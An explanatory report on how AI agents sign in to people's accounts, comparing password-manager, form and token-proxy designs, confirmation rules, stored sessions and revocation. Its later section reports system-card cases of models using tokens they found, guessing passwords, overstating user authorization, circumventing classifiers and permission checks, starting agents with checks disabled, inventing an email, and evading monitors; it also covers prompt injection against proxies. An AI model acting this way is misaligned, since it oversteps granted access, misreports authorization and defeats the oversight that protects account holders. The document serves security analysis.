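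On October 22, 2026, 1Password announced 1Password for Agents, a version for other companies' agents. According to TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*, an agent identifies itself with a unique digital key and the customer approves the login on a trusted device. 1Password then fills in the password and any one-time code. After the site accepts the login, 1Password removes what it entered so that the agent cannot read it later, according to Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026). A customer who changes a password only has to update it once in 1Password, no matter how many agents use it.

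Reports of the launch differ on which agents it supported. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* listed Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's personal agent Dots among those that already worked. TechRadar and Mynavi News reported that support would come first to Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, over the following days, and to the others later. Their schedule seems more reliable because it is more detailed and because Help Net Security also described 1Password support in Duet as planned. The service was free for individual and family accounts on 1Password.com, but customers with accounts on the company's European and Canadian sites could not use it at launch.

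Engadget also reports 1Password's claim that credentials cannot spread beyond the customer's own devices. That is plausible for 1Password for Claude until the password is submitted, because the browser runs on the customer's Mac. It is harder to see how the claim could hold for ChatGPT Work or Duet, because their browsers run in the cloud and a password has to reach the browser before anything can enter it on a page.

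A password manager also carries a risk, because it holds the logins for every account and a single breach could expose them all. On November 25, 2026, 1Password disclosed that an intruder had accessed an employee's GitHub account and that some customer names and email addresses were exposed. The company said the breach did not compromise the contents of any customer's vault, according to MacRumors.

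### A limited token that a proxy adds to each request

A limited OAuth token removes the need for a password, but if the harness gave the token to the model, the model could leak it just as easily. A proxy, which is a program between the agent and the service, avoids this by keeping the token and adding it to requests as they pass through.

If the electricity supplier did issue a token for reading bills, the agent company would store it in a vault, a protected database for secrets. To fetch a bill, the model would write a request that names the connection, perhaps "home electricity", but doesn't include the token. The proxy would check that the request is addressed to the supplier, add the token and forward the request. The model would receive only the supplier's response.

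The address check is essential because without it, hostile text could lead the agent to send a request to an attacker's server, and the proxy would attach the token.

Some programs refuse to start unless they find a token in their settings. Developers can give such a program a placeholder, such as "TOKEN_1", which the proxy replaces with the real token on requests to the right address. If the program contained a leftover debugging statement like those Chen and colleagues found, it would print the placeholder instead of the token, and a stranger who read it couldn't use it elsewhere. Anyone who controls the agent could still send requests through the proxy, so the placeholder doesn't protect the account from the agent.

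Help Net Security reports that Duet uses a separate service to add tokens for the apps a customer has connected. OpenAI recommends using connected apps instead of the cloud browser whenever an app can do the task. For remote connections to its programming agent Claude Code, Anthropic uses several short-lived credentials, each limited to one purpose and with its own expiry, so that a thief who obtains one gains little.

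### A test of one vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, analyze how credentials leak from agents and test a vault that works this way. They divide a leak into five stages. First, a secret enters a prompt or a settings file. Second, the software copies it into the context, logs and memory. Third, a trigger, such as prompt injection or an ordinary model error, causes the agent to disclose or misuse it. Fourth, the secret authorizes a harmful action. Fifth, because the secret is still valid, an attacker can use it again elsewhere.

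A vault can remove the first two stages, because a secret that never enters the context leaves no copies there. It cannot prevent the harmful action by itself, because an agent without the secret can still ask the proxy to delete something.

The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. They ran code inside the isolated environment that the product provides for agents and tried to find the credentials. One experiment had a connection to FRED, an economic data service, and the other had a connection to GitHub.

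In the GitHub experiment, the code requested the account's profile without supplying a credential. GitHub returned the profile, so the vault had added the credential on the way. The code could not see the credential in its outgoing request or in its environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read. The researchers also sent requests to echo services, websites that return a copy of whatever they receive. No credential appeared in the copies, so the vault had not attached one to those requests. A request to OpenAI's programming interface failed because it carried no credential, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential there either.

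In the FRED experiment, the code also checked 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, but none existed. It then tried two internal addresses where programs on a rented server can get the server's own credentials, and both attempts timed out after six seconds.

Kenney and colleagues report 16 probes in seven categories, and all 16 produced the secure result that the researchers had specified in advance. Five probes tested whether the vault confined the credential to the right service, one tested whether an authorized request worked, and the other five categories had two probes each.

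The request to FRED failed because the vault's settings put the key in a header, a labeled line sent with a web request, while FRED requires the key in the web address. The researchers scored security separately from whether the connection worked, so this failure does not reduce the 16 out of 16. They present it as evidence that a safely stored credential may still not work.

The failure also weakens some of the security results. The researchers explain that an authenticated request has to succeed, because otherwise finding no exposed key might only mean that the environment had no network access. In the FRED experiment the network worked, but no successful request confirmed that the vault was supplying a usable key. The GitHub results are therefore stronger evidence, although they cover fewer places where a key could be exposed, because the researchers searched files and server addresses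 only in the FRED experiment.

The researchers had reason to want the product to pass, and they tested it in their own account with connections they had configured. They acknowledge that 16 probes cannot show how often leaks occur. They did not test redirects, which forward a request from one address to another, or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over. They also did not verify the vault's encryption, audit logs or separation of customers' data. Their fixed list of probes included no hostile text steering a model toward the secret, and they say testing with such text would be the most valuable next step. They tested credentials for programming interfaces but not browser tools, so the study provides little evidence about website passwords.

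The researchers' estimates of the remaining risk still help show what a vault can do. They scored each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but a connection with more access than it needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because hiding a token doesn't reduce what the token permits.

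### Comparing the designs

| Design | What handles the secret before the website gets it | What checks the destination | What the model receives | Sign-in methods that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The browser, on the customer's computer or in the cloud | The customer | The signed-in page, and possibly the login as well if recording continues | Few in a local browser; passkeys may fail in a cloud browser |
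| Form in ChatGPT Work | ChatGPT's app and its cloud browser | A review model and the customer | The signed-in page | Sites that block automated browsers; OpenAI does not mention passkeys |
| Form in Claude Duet | The Claude app and its cloud browser | The customer; Help Net Security describes no automatic check | The signed-in page, without cookies | Not stated |
| 1Password for Claude | 1Password's software and the browser on the customer's Mac | A match with the saved website, and the customer | Login title, username, saved websites, success or failure, then the signed-in page | Passkeys; "Sign in with" buttons may fail |
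| 1Password for Agents | 1Password's software and the agent's browser | The customer; automatic checks may vary by agent | The signed-in page | Varies by agent |
| Token proxy | The vault and the proxy | The proxy, using permitted addresses | The service's response | Any service that does not issue tokens |

These designs all aim to keep the password away from the model, but they differ in whether the company running the agent handles it. In ChatGPT Work and Duet, the company's cloud browser has to receive the password in order to enter it. 1Password for Claude avoids this by working on the customer's computer, though it requires more software and a Mac.

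The electricity customer can't use the proxy because the supplier doesn't offer tokens. A customer who already uses 1Password on a Mac would probably do best with 1Password for Claude, because it automatically compares the page with the saved website and keeps the password off both companies' servers. On a phone, a secure form is more practical. Takeover is a useful fallback in either case, for instance when the site adds a CAPTCHA or the customer signs in with a passkey on the same computer.

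### What the agent can do after signing in

None of these designs controls what the agent does inside the account. For this reason, Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* recommends starting with a narrow task on a low-risk account.

A limited token can restrict what the agent does. For example, a token for reading bills would not let the agent cancel the electricity contract. Kenney and colleagues also recommend that ordinary software check each request's address, type and content before the proxy forwards it. This software could allow requests that read data and block those that change it, even if the token permits both.

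Once an agent has logged in with a password, only its harness or an extra check by the website can restrict what it does. For example, OpenAI designed ChatGPT Work to ask for confirmation before a consequential action, such as a payment or booking, even on a site the customer has already allowed.

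## When must an agent stop and ask before signing in?

Even when a password is hidden from the model, the agent may still need the user's permission to use it. The electricity customer, for example, asked only for a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules about when an agent must ask, but the rules differ between products, and some of Anthropic's contradict each other.

### OpenAI's confirmation levels

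OpenAI's rules go back to Operator, which launched in January 2025 with a model trained to ask before it finished an action with outside effects, such as sending an email. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for a question. On some sites, such as email services, Operator also paused whenever the user stopped watching. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but the tests didn't measure whether a user would notice a mistake.

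By June 2026, OpenAI was giving developers a more detailed policy with three levels of confirmation:

| Level | What the agent must do | Examples that affect accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | Let the user perform the step | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Confirmation every time | Ask immediately before the action | Creating an API key; changing account permissions; solving a CAPTCHA; deleting data; confirming a payment |
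| Prior approval | Go ahead if the original request explicitly allowed it, and otherwise ask right before the action | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; sending sensitive data for a use the user has approved |

OpenAI does not explain each placement, but most make sense. Whoever chooses a new password controls the account, and if the model chose it, the password would be in its context from the start. An API key can keep working long after the task ends. A login is easier to undo because the user can sign out, although that doesn't reverse anything the agent did while signed in.

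OpenAI also requires an agent to ask before typing sensitive data, including passwords, one-time codes and API keys, unless the user has already approved that specific use. It counts typing as transmission. A web page can read a field while someone is typing in it and send the contents away before anyone clicks "Sign in", so asking just before that click may be too late. The same rule applies to opening a web address that contains sensitive data, so an agent that finds a sign-in link in the user's email should ask before opening it.

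OpenAI also forbids the agent to infer, guess or invent sensitive data. The agent may use only values the user has provided or explicitly authorized. If the supplier rejects "Heron&42", the agent must not try "Heron&43" on the assumption that the customer changes one digit at a time. It also must not work out a birth date from old emails to answer a security question.

For the electricity bill, whether the agent must ask depends on how the customer phrased the request. "Sign in to my supplier's site with my saved password and download the latest bill" explicitly approves both the login and the use of the password, so the agent can go ahead. "Get my latest electricity bill" mentions neither, so the agent has to ask when it reaches the login form. "Get my latest bill from the supplier's website" is less clear, because it names the site but doesn't mention signing in. OpenAI's instruction for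 unclear cases is to ask, and its other advice is consistent with that. It tells developers to keep a person involved in "authenticated flows" (work behind a login), and it tells Codex users to avoid tasks that require secrets unless they are present to approve each step.

In November 2026, OpenAI's main guide for developers contained only a short summary of this policy and a link to OpenAI's separate guidance on confirmation and consent. That guidance has the same three levels as in June but is firmer about where the check belongs. It states that the model's request to act is not the user's permission, and it tells developers to enforce the rules in their own software and use instructions to the model only as a supplement. If the model returns several actions at once, the software must stop before the first one that needs confirmation. If the user refuses, the software must tell the model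 which actions ran and which did not before the model continues.

Agents that write code need special care because one short script could open the supplier's site, type the password, download the bill and change the contract. OpenAI's sample program prints each script and runs it only if the user types "yes". A user who approves a page of code has probably not checked whether it includes a login. OpenAI calls this approach a cautious demonstration and warns that a real product must enforce rules for particular actions.

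### Conflicting rules for Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has three permission modes. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, in its version of August 2026, describes them as follows:

- In "Manually approve", Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and the steps it will take. After the user approves the plan, Claude works within it, but asks again before sensitive steps such as entering sensitive information.
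- In "Automatically approve", an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those that look unsafe. Claude then tries a safer route or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking at every step.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude never pauses to ask and nothing checks its actions.

A user can also choose to always allow actions on one site. Even then, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. Granting an authorization presumably includes approving another app's access to the account.

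The guide contradicts itself about passwords. It says Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information in every permission mode, but also that Claude never pauses in "Skip all approvals". Both can be true only if the user gave permission in the original request, and Anthropic does not suggest that reading.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also gives conflicting rules. The version of November 21, 2026 lists "Inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do, but elsewhere gives entering sensitive information as an example of an action that Claude confirms with the user. An electricity customer cannot tell from this article whether Claude is banned from entering the supplier's password or may enter it with permission. For a separate product, Anthropic instead advises developers to put the username and password in the prompt.

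The ban may cover only sensitive credit card or identity data, which the permissions guide separately forbids Claude to handle. The safety article may loosely summarize that rule. But Anthropic does not define "sensitive data" in either place, and most people would include a password. The cautious reading is that Claude should not type the password at all. The customer can type it, or 1Password can fill it in, as Anthropic suggests in the safety article.

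The default mode also matters, since many people never change it. When Claude in Chrome runs as part of Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, it starts in "Automatically approve". Customers who keep that setting depend on the automatic check to recognize most of the actions that need approval. To judge an action, the check can look at the newest screenshot. Anthropic may store that image with its records, so a one-time code visible on the screen could be stored too.

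### Approving a site and approving an action

ChatGPT Work treats permission to open a website separately from permission to take a particular action there. OpenAI offers three settings for opening sites. "Always ask", the default, sends every request for access to the user. "Auto approve" has ChatGPT review the address and ask the user only if it looks unsafe. "Always allow" lets the agent open any site, and OpenAI recommends against it. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting.

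On an allowed site, OpenAI requires separate confirmation for actions such as payments and bookings. It does not list signing in among them, but the sign-in form serves much the same purpose, because a user who checks the web address and types a password has clearly agreed to the login.

The customer gives that agreement only when the sign-in form appears. The session continues into later tasks, so next month the agent may open the account without seeing the form. If the customer has also permanently allowed the site, the agent may reach a page with bank details without asking at all. Reading that page is neither a payment nor a booking, so it probably doesn't trigger a confirmation.

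Claude Duet's rules focus on actions. According to Help Net Security, Duet asks before it sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information, and the request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content. Payments and new accounts need approval every time. Even with approval, Duet may not enter someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts. The same rules apply to routines that Duet runs in the background.

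The Italian technology site Punto Informatico lists logins and signing documents among the actions that need approval, while Help Net Security does not mention logins. The difference may matter little in practice, because the customer has to fill in Duet's password form anyway. The ban on entering other people's accounts could affect ordinary households. If the electricity account is in a partner's name, Duet presumably has to refuse, even if the partner doesn't object.

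The companies' rules for common account actions compare as follows:

| Action | OpenAI's developer guidance | Claude in Chrome | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in with a password | Prior approval is enough if explicit | Ask or never, depending on which Anthropic rule applies | Ask, though accounts differ |
| Change a password | User completes the final step | Not listed | Not stated |
| Create an account | Not listed | Never | Ask every time |
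| Make a payment | Ask every time | Never | Ask every time |
| Move money between bank accounts | Ask every time, as a financial transaction | Never | Never |
| Solve a CAPTCHA | Ask every time | Never | Not stated |

Two Anthropic products therefore treat purchases and new accounts in opposite ways. The Chrome guide dates from August and Duet from October, so Anthropic may have become more permissive in between. It may also have more confidence in Duet's approval card, which is outside the model. A customer who uses both products can't assume that one will handle these actions the way the other does.

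### A good confirmation and a bad one

When the agent reaches the expired session, it could show the customer this message:

> I need to log in to continue. Is that OK?

The message leaves out the site, the account and the reason for signing in. A customer who reads it on a phone an hour after asking for the bill may not remember which task it belongs to. The message would look the same if the agent were on a fake login page. It would also be unclear whether a "yes" lets the agent sign in again later.

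A better version for a customer who uses a password manager would be:

> Your electricity supplier has signed you out. May I sign in once at account.supplier.example to download your latest bill?
>
> Your password manager will fill in the login called "Home electricity". I won't see the password. If the supplier sends a code to your phone, you will need to enter it yourself.
>
> After signing in, I could also reach your bank details and the form for ending your contract. I won't change anything there.
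>
> Sign in once | I'll sign in myself | Cancel

This meets OpenAI's requirements for a confirmation, under which the agent must explain the action and the risk, identify the data and its recipient, and give the reason for sending it. The standard has become stricter since OpenAI published an example in which Operator drafted an email requesting a password reset and asked whether to send it. Operator's question named the action and the recipient but no risk, although a password reset can give someone else control of an account.

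Some parts of the message should not come from the model, because a deceptive page may trick it into reporting the wrong address. The harness can take the address from the browser and the account label from the password manager, so that the model supplies only the stated purpose. The model also should not be able to press the buttons. Anthropic designed Duet's approval card so that nothing the agent reads can answer it.

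The customer's approval should apply only to the page they saw. One of OpenAI's sample programs checks each click before allowing it, and again immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed since the approval. Likewise, if the browser has moved to a different address by the time the customer taps "Sign in once", the software should discard the approval and ask again.

OpenAI wants the agent to do as much safe work as possible and then ask immediately before the risky step, partly so the customer doesn't have to approve a login that the task may never need. OpenAI also lets the agent combine several actions in one question if they are about to happen and are well defined. "Sign in and download the October bill" would qualify, but "Sign in and sort out my account" would not, because nobody knows yet what sorting out the account will involve.

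Asking at the last moment is less helpful to a customer who starts a task and leaves for a meeting. That customer would do better to give permission for the login in the original request, if the agent can sign in without them. Otherwise the agent should wait, and should not treat silence as approval, however long it lasts.

### When the site asks again during the task

Suppose the customer approves the login and the agent reaches the list of bills. It then clicks a link called "Payment details", and the supplier asks for the password again. This re-authentication keeps someone who finds an unlocked computer from changing the bank account on file. Downloading a bill should not require it, so the agent has probably left its task.

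A second login prompt may also appear because the task took so long that the session expired. Or the customer may have noticed something odd and signed out every device, and an agent that signs back in would undo that precaution. The form may also be fake. The agent often can't tell these cases apart from a screenshot, and the customer could not have considered them when approving the first login. The agent should therefore ask the customer to decide again and explain what it was doing when the prompt appeared.

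OpenAI's confirmation levels do not mention re-authentication. But OpenAI tells developers not to include unclear future steps in a confirmation, and a second password prompt is a clear example of one, because nobody knew at the start that it would appear or why. This counts against the argument that permission to log in to a site covers every login prompt there until the task ends.

Takeover works well here because a person has to act each time. OpenAI promises in *ChatGPT agent*, its help page for an agent with a virtual browser, that the software captures no screenshots while the user is in control. Afterward the agent tries to continue from where it stopped, though it may have to restart the run or ask the user again.

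1Password for Claude may be less strict, because an approved login remains available until the session ends. It is unclear whether 1Password would ask the customer again if the supplier's site prompted for the password a second time. Filling it in automatically would be convenient after a routine expiry, but would defeat the purpose of the supplier's check before a change of bank details.

An agent should be even more cautious when a site asks for a one-time code. The code is a second factor, or separate evidence that the account holder is present. It should stop someone who has stolen the password but doesn't have the account holder's phone or access to their email. An agent with access to both the login page and the inbox can pass this check alone by entering the password, waiting for the email and copying the code. Anyone who gains control of that agent also has both factors.

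This combination of access is already common. One of OpenAI's sample tasks for ChatGPT Work is to track a package using details from a connected email account and a tracking website. Finding a six-digit sign-in code in an email is technically no different from finding a tracking number.

The customer also loses a warning, because an unexpected code is often the first sign that someone else knows the password. Many messages say what the code is for, such as "Use 402913 to confirm your new bank account". A customer who only wanted a bill would stop when they read that, but an agent looking for six digits might ignore the rest of the sentence.

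OpenAI's guidance classifies one-time codes as sensitive data and limits the agent to values that the user provided or explicitly authorized. The agent also may not treat an email as permission. The guidance has no specific rule about codes in an inbox, but it follows from these rules that access to the inbox for sorting mail does not include permission to use the codes in it. If the user writes "the code will be in my email, go ahead and use it", OpenAI's rules appear to allow that, but the user gives up most of the benefit of the second factor. This may be acceptable for a newspaper subscription, but an account that shows bank details should have better protection.

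Password managers already weaken the separation between password and code. 1Password, for example, can store the password and generate the code, so people who want the strongest protection keep the two apart. But 1Password still needs the customer's approval, while an agent that reads codes from an inbox can sign in without anyone approving it.

### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation protects the account only if the user considers it before tapping "yes". Evidence from programming, not logins, suggests that people often don't. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

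Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

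Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, which it used to support making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026. The testers were doing paid work and may have had less to lose than people who use an agent on their own accounts. Dangerous commands can be hard to recognize, while a request such as "sign in to your electricity supplier" is easy to understand. The experiment shows that people approve dangerous requests, but the published accounts don't compare testers who saw many prompts with testers who saw few, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from fatigue and how much from not understanding the command.

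Help Net Security also reports that, in an analysis of flagged sessions from real use, manual approval was more than twice as likely as auto mode to lead to harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested. It adds that many users had changed their settings to weaken or bypass the permission checks. This may be the greatest harm of asking too often, because someone who turns off prompts out of irritation also turns off the important ones.

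Anthropic draws the same conclusion for its consumer products. It warns that with Duet, "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and it expects to keep adjusting how often Duet asks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes separate permissions for each type of action, such as letting Claude read a calendar freely but requiring approval for an invitation. The company considers this intuitive for simple tasks but more of a problem when a task takes dozens of actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a compromise for apps that users connect to ChatGPT. An approval card can include an option to allow future low-risk actions on the same account, while riskier ones may still need confirmation.

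Automatic review is a good substitute for many prompts but is less suited to logins. A classifier can judge whether a command would delete files or whether an address looks suspicious. It has much less evidence for judging whether the user wants an agent in this account today when the site is genuine. Duet's separate check assesses whether an action matches the user's intent, but a request for "my latest bill" leaves that intent uncertain, and asking is the only reliable way to find out. Automatic review also makes mistakes. Even after improvements, Claude Code's classifier missed 7% of the simulated attacks in a test with the safety company Apollo Research, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-risk changes themselves.

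Logins are also rare compared with clicks and commands, so an agent can ask before each one without asking often. Fetching the bill might take 30 actions, but the customer would see only one request to sign in and perhaps one for the code. Asking again before opening the list of bills or saving the file would add little protection and would make the customer more likely to approve the next login without reading the address. A fingerprint check may slow people down more than an ordinary button, but the experiment with 1,053 testers did not compare the two.

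## What may an agent keep and use again after signing in?

Suppose the customer approved one sign-in in October, and the agent downloaded the electricity bill. In November, the customer asks the same agent to look for a cheaper tariff. The agent's browser may still be signed in to the supplier's website, so the agent could open the account without entering a password or code or asking the customer, even though the customer had only agreed to let it download a bill.

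### Four kinds of reuse

An agent can reuse a credential later in the same task, in a later task or on another website. It can also use a credential that nobody gave it, such as a password in an email it happens to read. These cases call for different kinds of permission.

Within one task, the customer's approval covers every step of a single sign-in, even if the supplier asks for the email address and password on separate pages. If the site requires the password again later, the agent should ask for approval again, unless the customer has already given it by writing "if the site signs you out before the download finishes, you may sign in once more".

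A later task needs either a new approval or a standing permission that clearly includes it. "Download my electricity bill every month until March" specifies the account, the job and an end date. That permission doesn't allow the agent to compare tariffs in November, even though it would use the same login.

Models sometimes treat an old approval as covering a new action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example from an audit in which another model tests Claude in staged situations. Claude had a reminder to get the user's explicit confirmation before deleting data, and to treat earlier approvals "as scoped to the action that was approved, not as standing authorization". Claude reasoned that the user's message in the previous turn, "clean up the batch", was enough, and deleted 120 jobs. The same reasoning applied to logins would let an agent treat an approval given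 for October as permission to sign in again in November. A harness can prevent this by storing each approval with its task and end date, and checking that record itself before the agent opens the account.

An agent needs approval that names the other website before it uses a password or session there. Many people have one password for several accounts, so "Heron&42" might also open the customer's gas account. If the agent tries it there and the page is fake, the attacker gets a password that works at the electricity supplier. Password managers prevent most of this because they fill in a login only on the websites saved with it. But a session can also give access to other sites. Someone who is signed in to Google can often use "Sign in with Google" elsewhere without typing anything, so an agent with that session could enter accounts the customer never mentioned.

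Coming across a credential doesn't give the agent permission to keep or use it. If the credential belongs to the customer, the agent can tell them where it is, without repeating it, and ask whether to use it. If it belongs to a partner or a colleague, the customer can't give permission on that person's behalf.

### The session remains after sign-in

A form or password manager that hides the password from the model doesn't protect the session that follows. MacStories explains that ChatGPT Work's cloud browser saves the cookies that let it return to a signed-in account. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that these cookies are a bigger concern than the password, because they are stored on a remote computer that keeps running after the customer shuts their laptop.

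A session that is still open can also bypass a password manager's approval prompt. Claude needs the customer's approval again in each new agent session before 1Password fills in a login. But 1Password for Claude works in the customer's own browser, where the supplier's cookie normally stays after the task. If that cookie is still valid in November, Claude will already be signed in and won't need the password, so the customer won't get an approval prompt.

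Products differ in what they keep and for how long:

| Product | What it keeps | When it ends without action by the user | How the user can end it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Signed-in sessions | When the website's session expires | Clear the data for one site or all sites |
| Browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | Cookies and signed-in status | No limit stated | Clear them in the app's settings |
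| Built-in browser in Claude Cowork | Logins, including imported cookies | No limit stated | Sign out at the website |
| 1Password for Claude | An encrypted copy of approved logins | When the task ends, or after nine hours at most | Close the browser |
| Claude Duet | Conversation history and memory | No limit stated | Delete the history and reset the memory |

For the cloud browser, the website sets how long a login lasts. Many consumer sites keep people signed in for weeks, much longer than NIST recommends for its middle assurance level. Some also extend the session at every visit, so an agent that checks such a site weekly could stay signed in indefinitely after a single login.

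1Password's nine-hour limit applies to its temporary copy of the password and does not end the supplier's session. The browser extension keeps the copy in memory, never writes it to disk, and destroys it when the agent signals that the task is complete. If Claude stops halfway to wait for the customer, it may not send that signal, and the copy could last until the browser closes or the nine hours run out. 1Password records each approval in the account's usage history, so the customer can later check which logins 1Password released.

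Claude Cowork's browser is separate from the customer's own and starts without any logins. But when it first opens, it offers to import cookies from the customer's usual browser, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. Every site on the import list is selected by default, with banks, email services and sign-in providers labeled and placed at the top. A customer who accepts the list unchanged gives Claude all of those sessions. In the same article, Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts or medical information, and leaving those sites unselected would fit that advice better. Claude asks for permission before it first acts on a site. Anthropic doesn't promise that Claude will ask again in later tasks, and warns that Claude can use any login in the browser in future Cowork sessions on that computer.

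Claude and Duet share their connected apps, so disconnecting an email account stops both from reading new messages, according to Help Net Security. Disconnecting doesn't erase Duet's memory of old messages, but deleting the whole account removes everything stored.

### How a user ends access

The customer can end the agent's access in several ways, but each one leaves something in force.

| Step | What it ends | What may remain |
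|---|---|---|
| Sign out in the agent's browser | That browser's session with the site | Sessions in other browsers, tokens, the password |
| Choose "sign out of all devices" on the site | All browser sessions, including the agent's | Tokens for connected apps on some services, the password |
| Clear the site's data in the agent's browser | The browser's copy of the cookie | The session itself, if someone has copied the cookie |
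| Revoke a token or disconnect an app | The app's ability to obtain new access | An access token already issued, until it expires; browser sessions; information in memory |
| Change the password | Sign-ins with the old password | Open sessions on some sites, tokens, passkeys |
| Delete the agent's history and memory | Information stored there | All access to the account |

Signing out sends the website a request to end the session, while clearing data only deletes the cookie from one browser, so the website may still accept a copy of it. The two look the same to the customer because the agent meets a login page next time either way. It is safer to sign out first and then clear the data. In ChatGPT Work, the customer can take over the cloud browser and sign out there.

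Notebookcheck writes that a user can't sign the agent out from the website and has to use ChatGPT's settings. That is true of the ordinary sign-out button, which normally ends only the session in the user's own browser. But if the website offers an option to sign out all devices, the user can sign the agent out that way, even if they can't open ChatGPT.

A customer can easily clear the wrong browser, because the cloud browser and the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app keep separate cookies, and OpenAI also has a Chrome extension that uses the customer's existing Chrome sessions. Someone who has used all three may have three sessions with the supplier, and clearing one leaves the others open. Deleting the browsing history may not be enough either. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, this also deletes the memories based on that history, but passwords and other sign-in data have a separate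 control under the advanced settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*.

After a routine download, signing out and clearing the site's data is enough. The customer should also change the password if they typed it into the chat or have reason to think someone else knows it. In that case, they should change it before signing out all devices, because otherwise anyone with the old password could sign back in. They should do this in a browser the agent doesn't control, so the new password doesn't end up in a screenshot.

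Connected apps are easy to forget because they never show a login page again. Privacy International's *Claude*, a guide to the assistant's privacy settings, recommends reviewing connected apps regularly and disconnecting any that are no longer needed.

### When models use credentials they found

Several system cards from 2026 describe models that used credentials nobody had given them, or tried to get into a service without any.

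In February, Anthropic reported two cases from its staff's trial use of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't signed in. It searched for a token without asking the user to sign in, found one that someone had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. Anthropic says the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else.

In the other case, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer it was running on, and used it to post in a public channel from the user's account. The model had broad permissions on that computer by design, which makes this case less clear-cut. Still, permission to use a computer doesn't normally include permission to send messages in its owner's name.

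An automated monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code found occasional further cases of this kind. Anthropic gives no rate for them.

Anthropic also tested the behavior directly by altering computer tasks so that the model could not complete them as intended and adding an obviously improper shortcut, such as credentials that would get it past a login page. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5. This result is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't separate credentials from other shortcuts. In the same tasks, Opus 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to find other workarounds without asking. For instance, when it couldn't find an email it was supposed to forward, it sometimes invented one and sent it.

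Instructions to the model reduced such behavior in programming, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly. The instructions did not reduce it when the model worked through a graphical interface, as an agent does on an electricity supplier's website.

The Opus 5 system card, from July, describes an intermediate version of the model that was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Anthropic calls attempts at illegitimate access "very rare". Together with attempts to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions, they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses from the model) that Anthropic monitored.

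This figure is hard to apply to logins. A task with 30 responses has 30 chances for such an attempt, so the rate per task could be as high as 0.3%. Most responses also have nothing to do with a login, so the rate could be much higher in tasks where the agent is locked out. Anthropic doesn't report the rate for those tasks.

A model may also exaggerate the permission it has. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal, though the motive makes little difference to a person whose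 token an agent uses without permission.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as gaining excessive access or circumventing controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. These categories cover much more than the use of credentials an agent finds.

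OpenAI's additional remedy is to monitor Astra for misbehavior whenever outside users run it with tools. The company acknowledges that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to.

All these reports come from the companies that sell the models, and none describes a consumer's account with an ordinary website. But in the GitHub case and the guessed-password case, the model turned to improper access when it had no working login. An agent whose session with the supplier has expired also has no working login. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping credentials unrelated to the task out of the agent's browser profile and folders. Developers can give the agent an easy way to stop and ask for a login.

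### Staying signed in or signing in again

A stored session lets the agent work in the background without the customer having to be available for each login. Frequent logins also carry risks, because each one is another chance to enter a password on a fake page or to fail an attempt that counts toward a lockout. Someone who sees password requests every day is also less likely to notice a false one, such as an imitation of Duet's password form.

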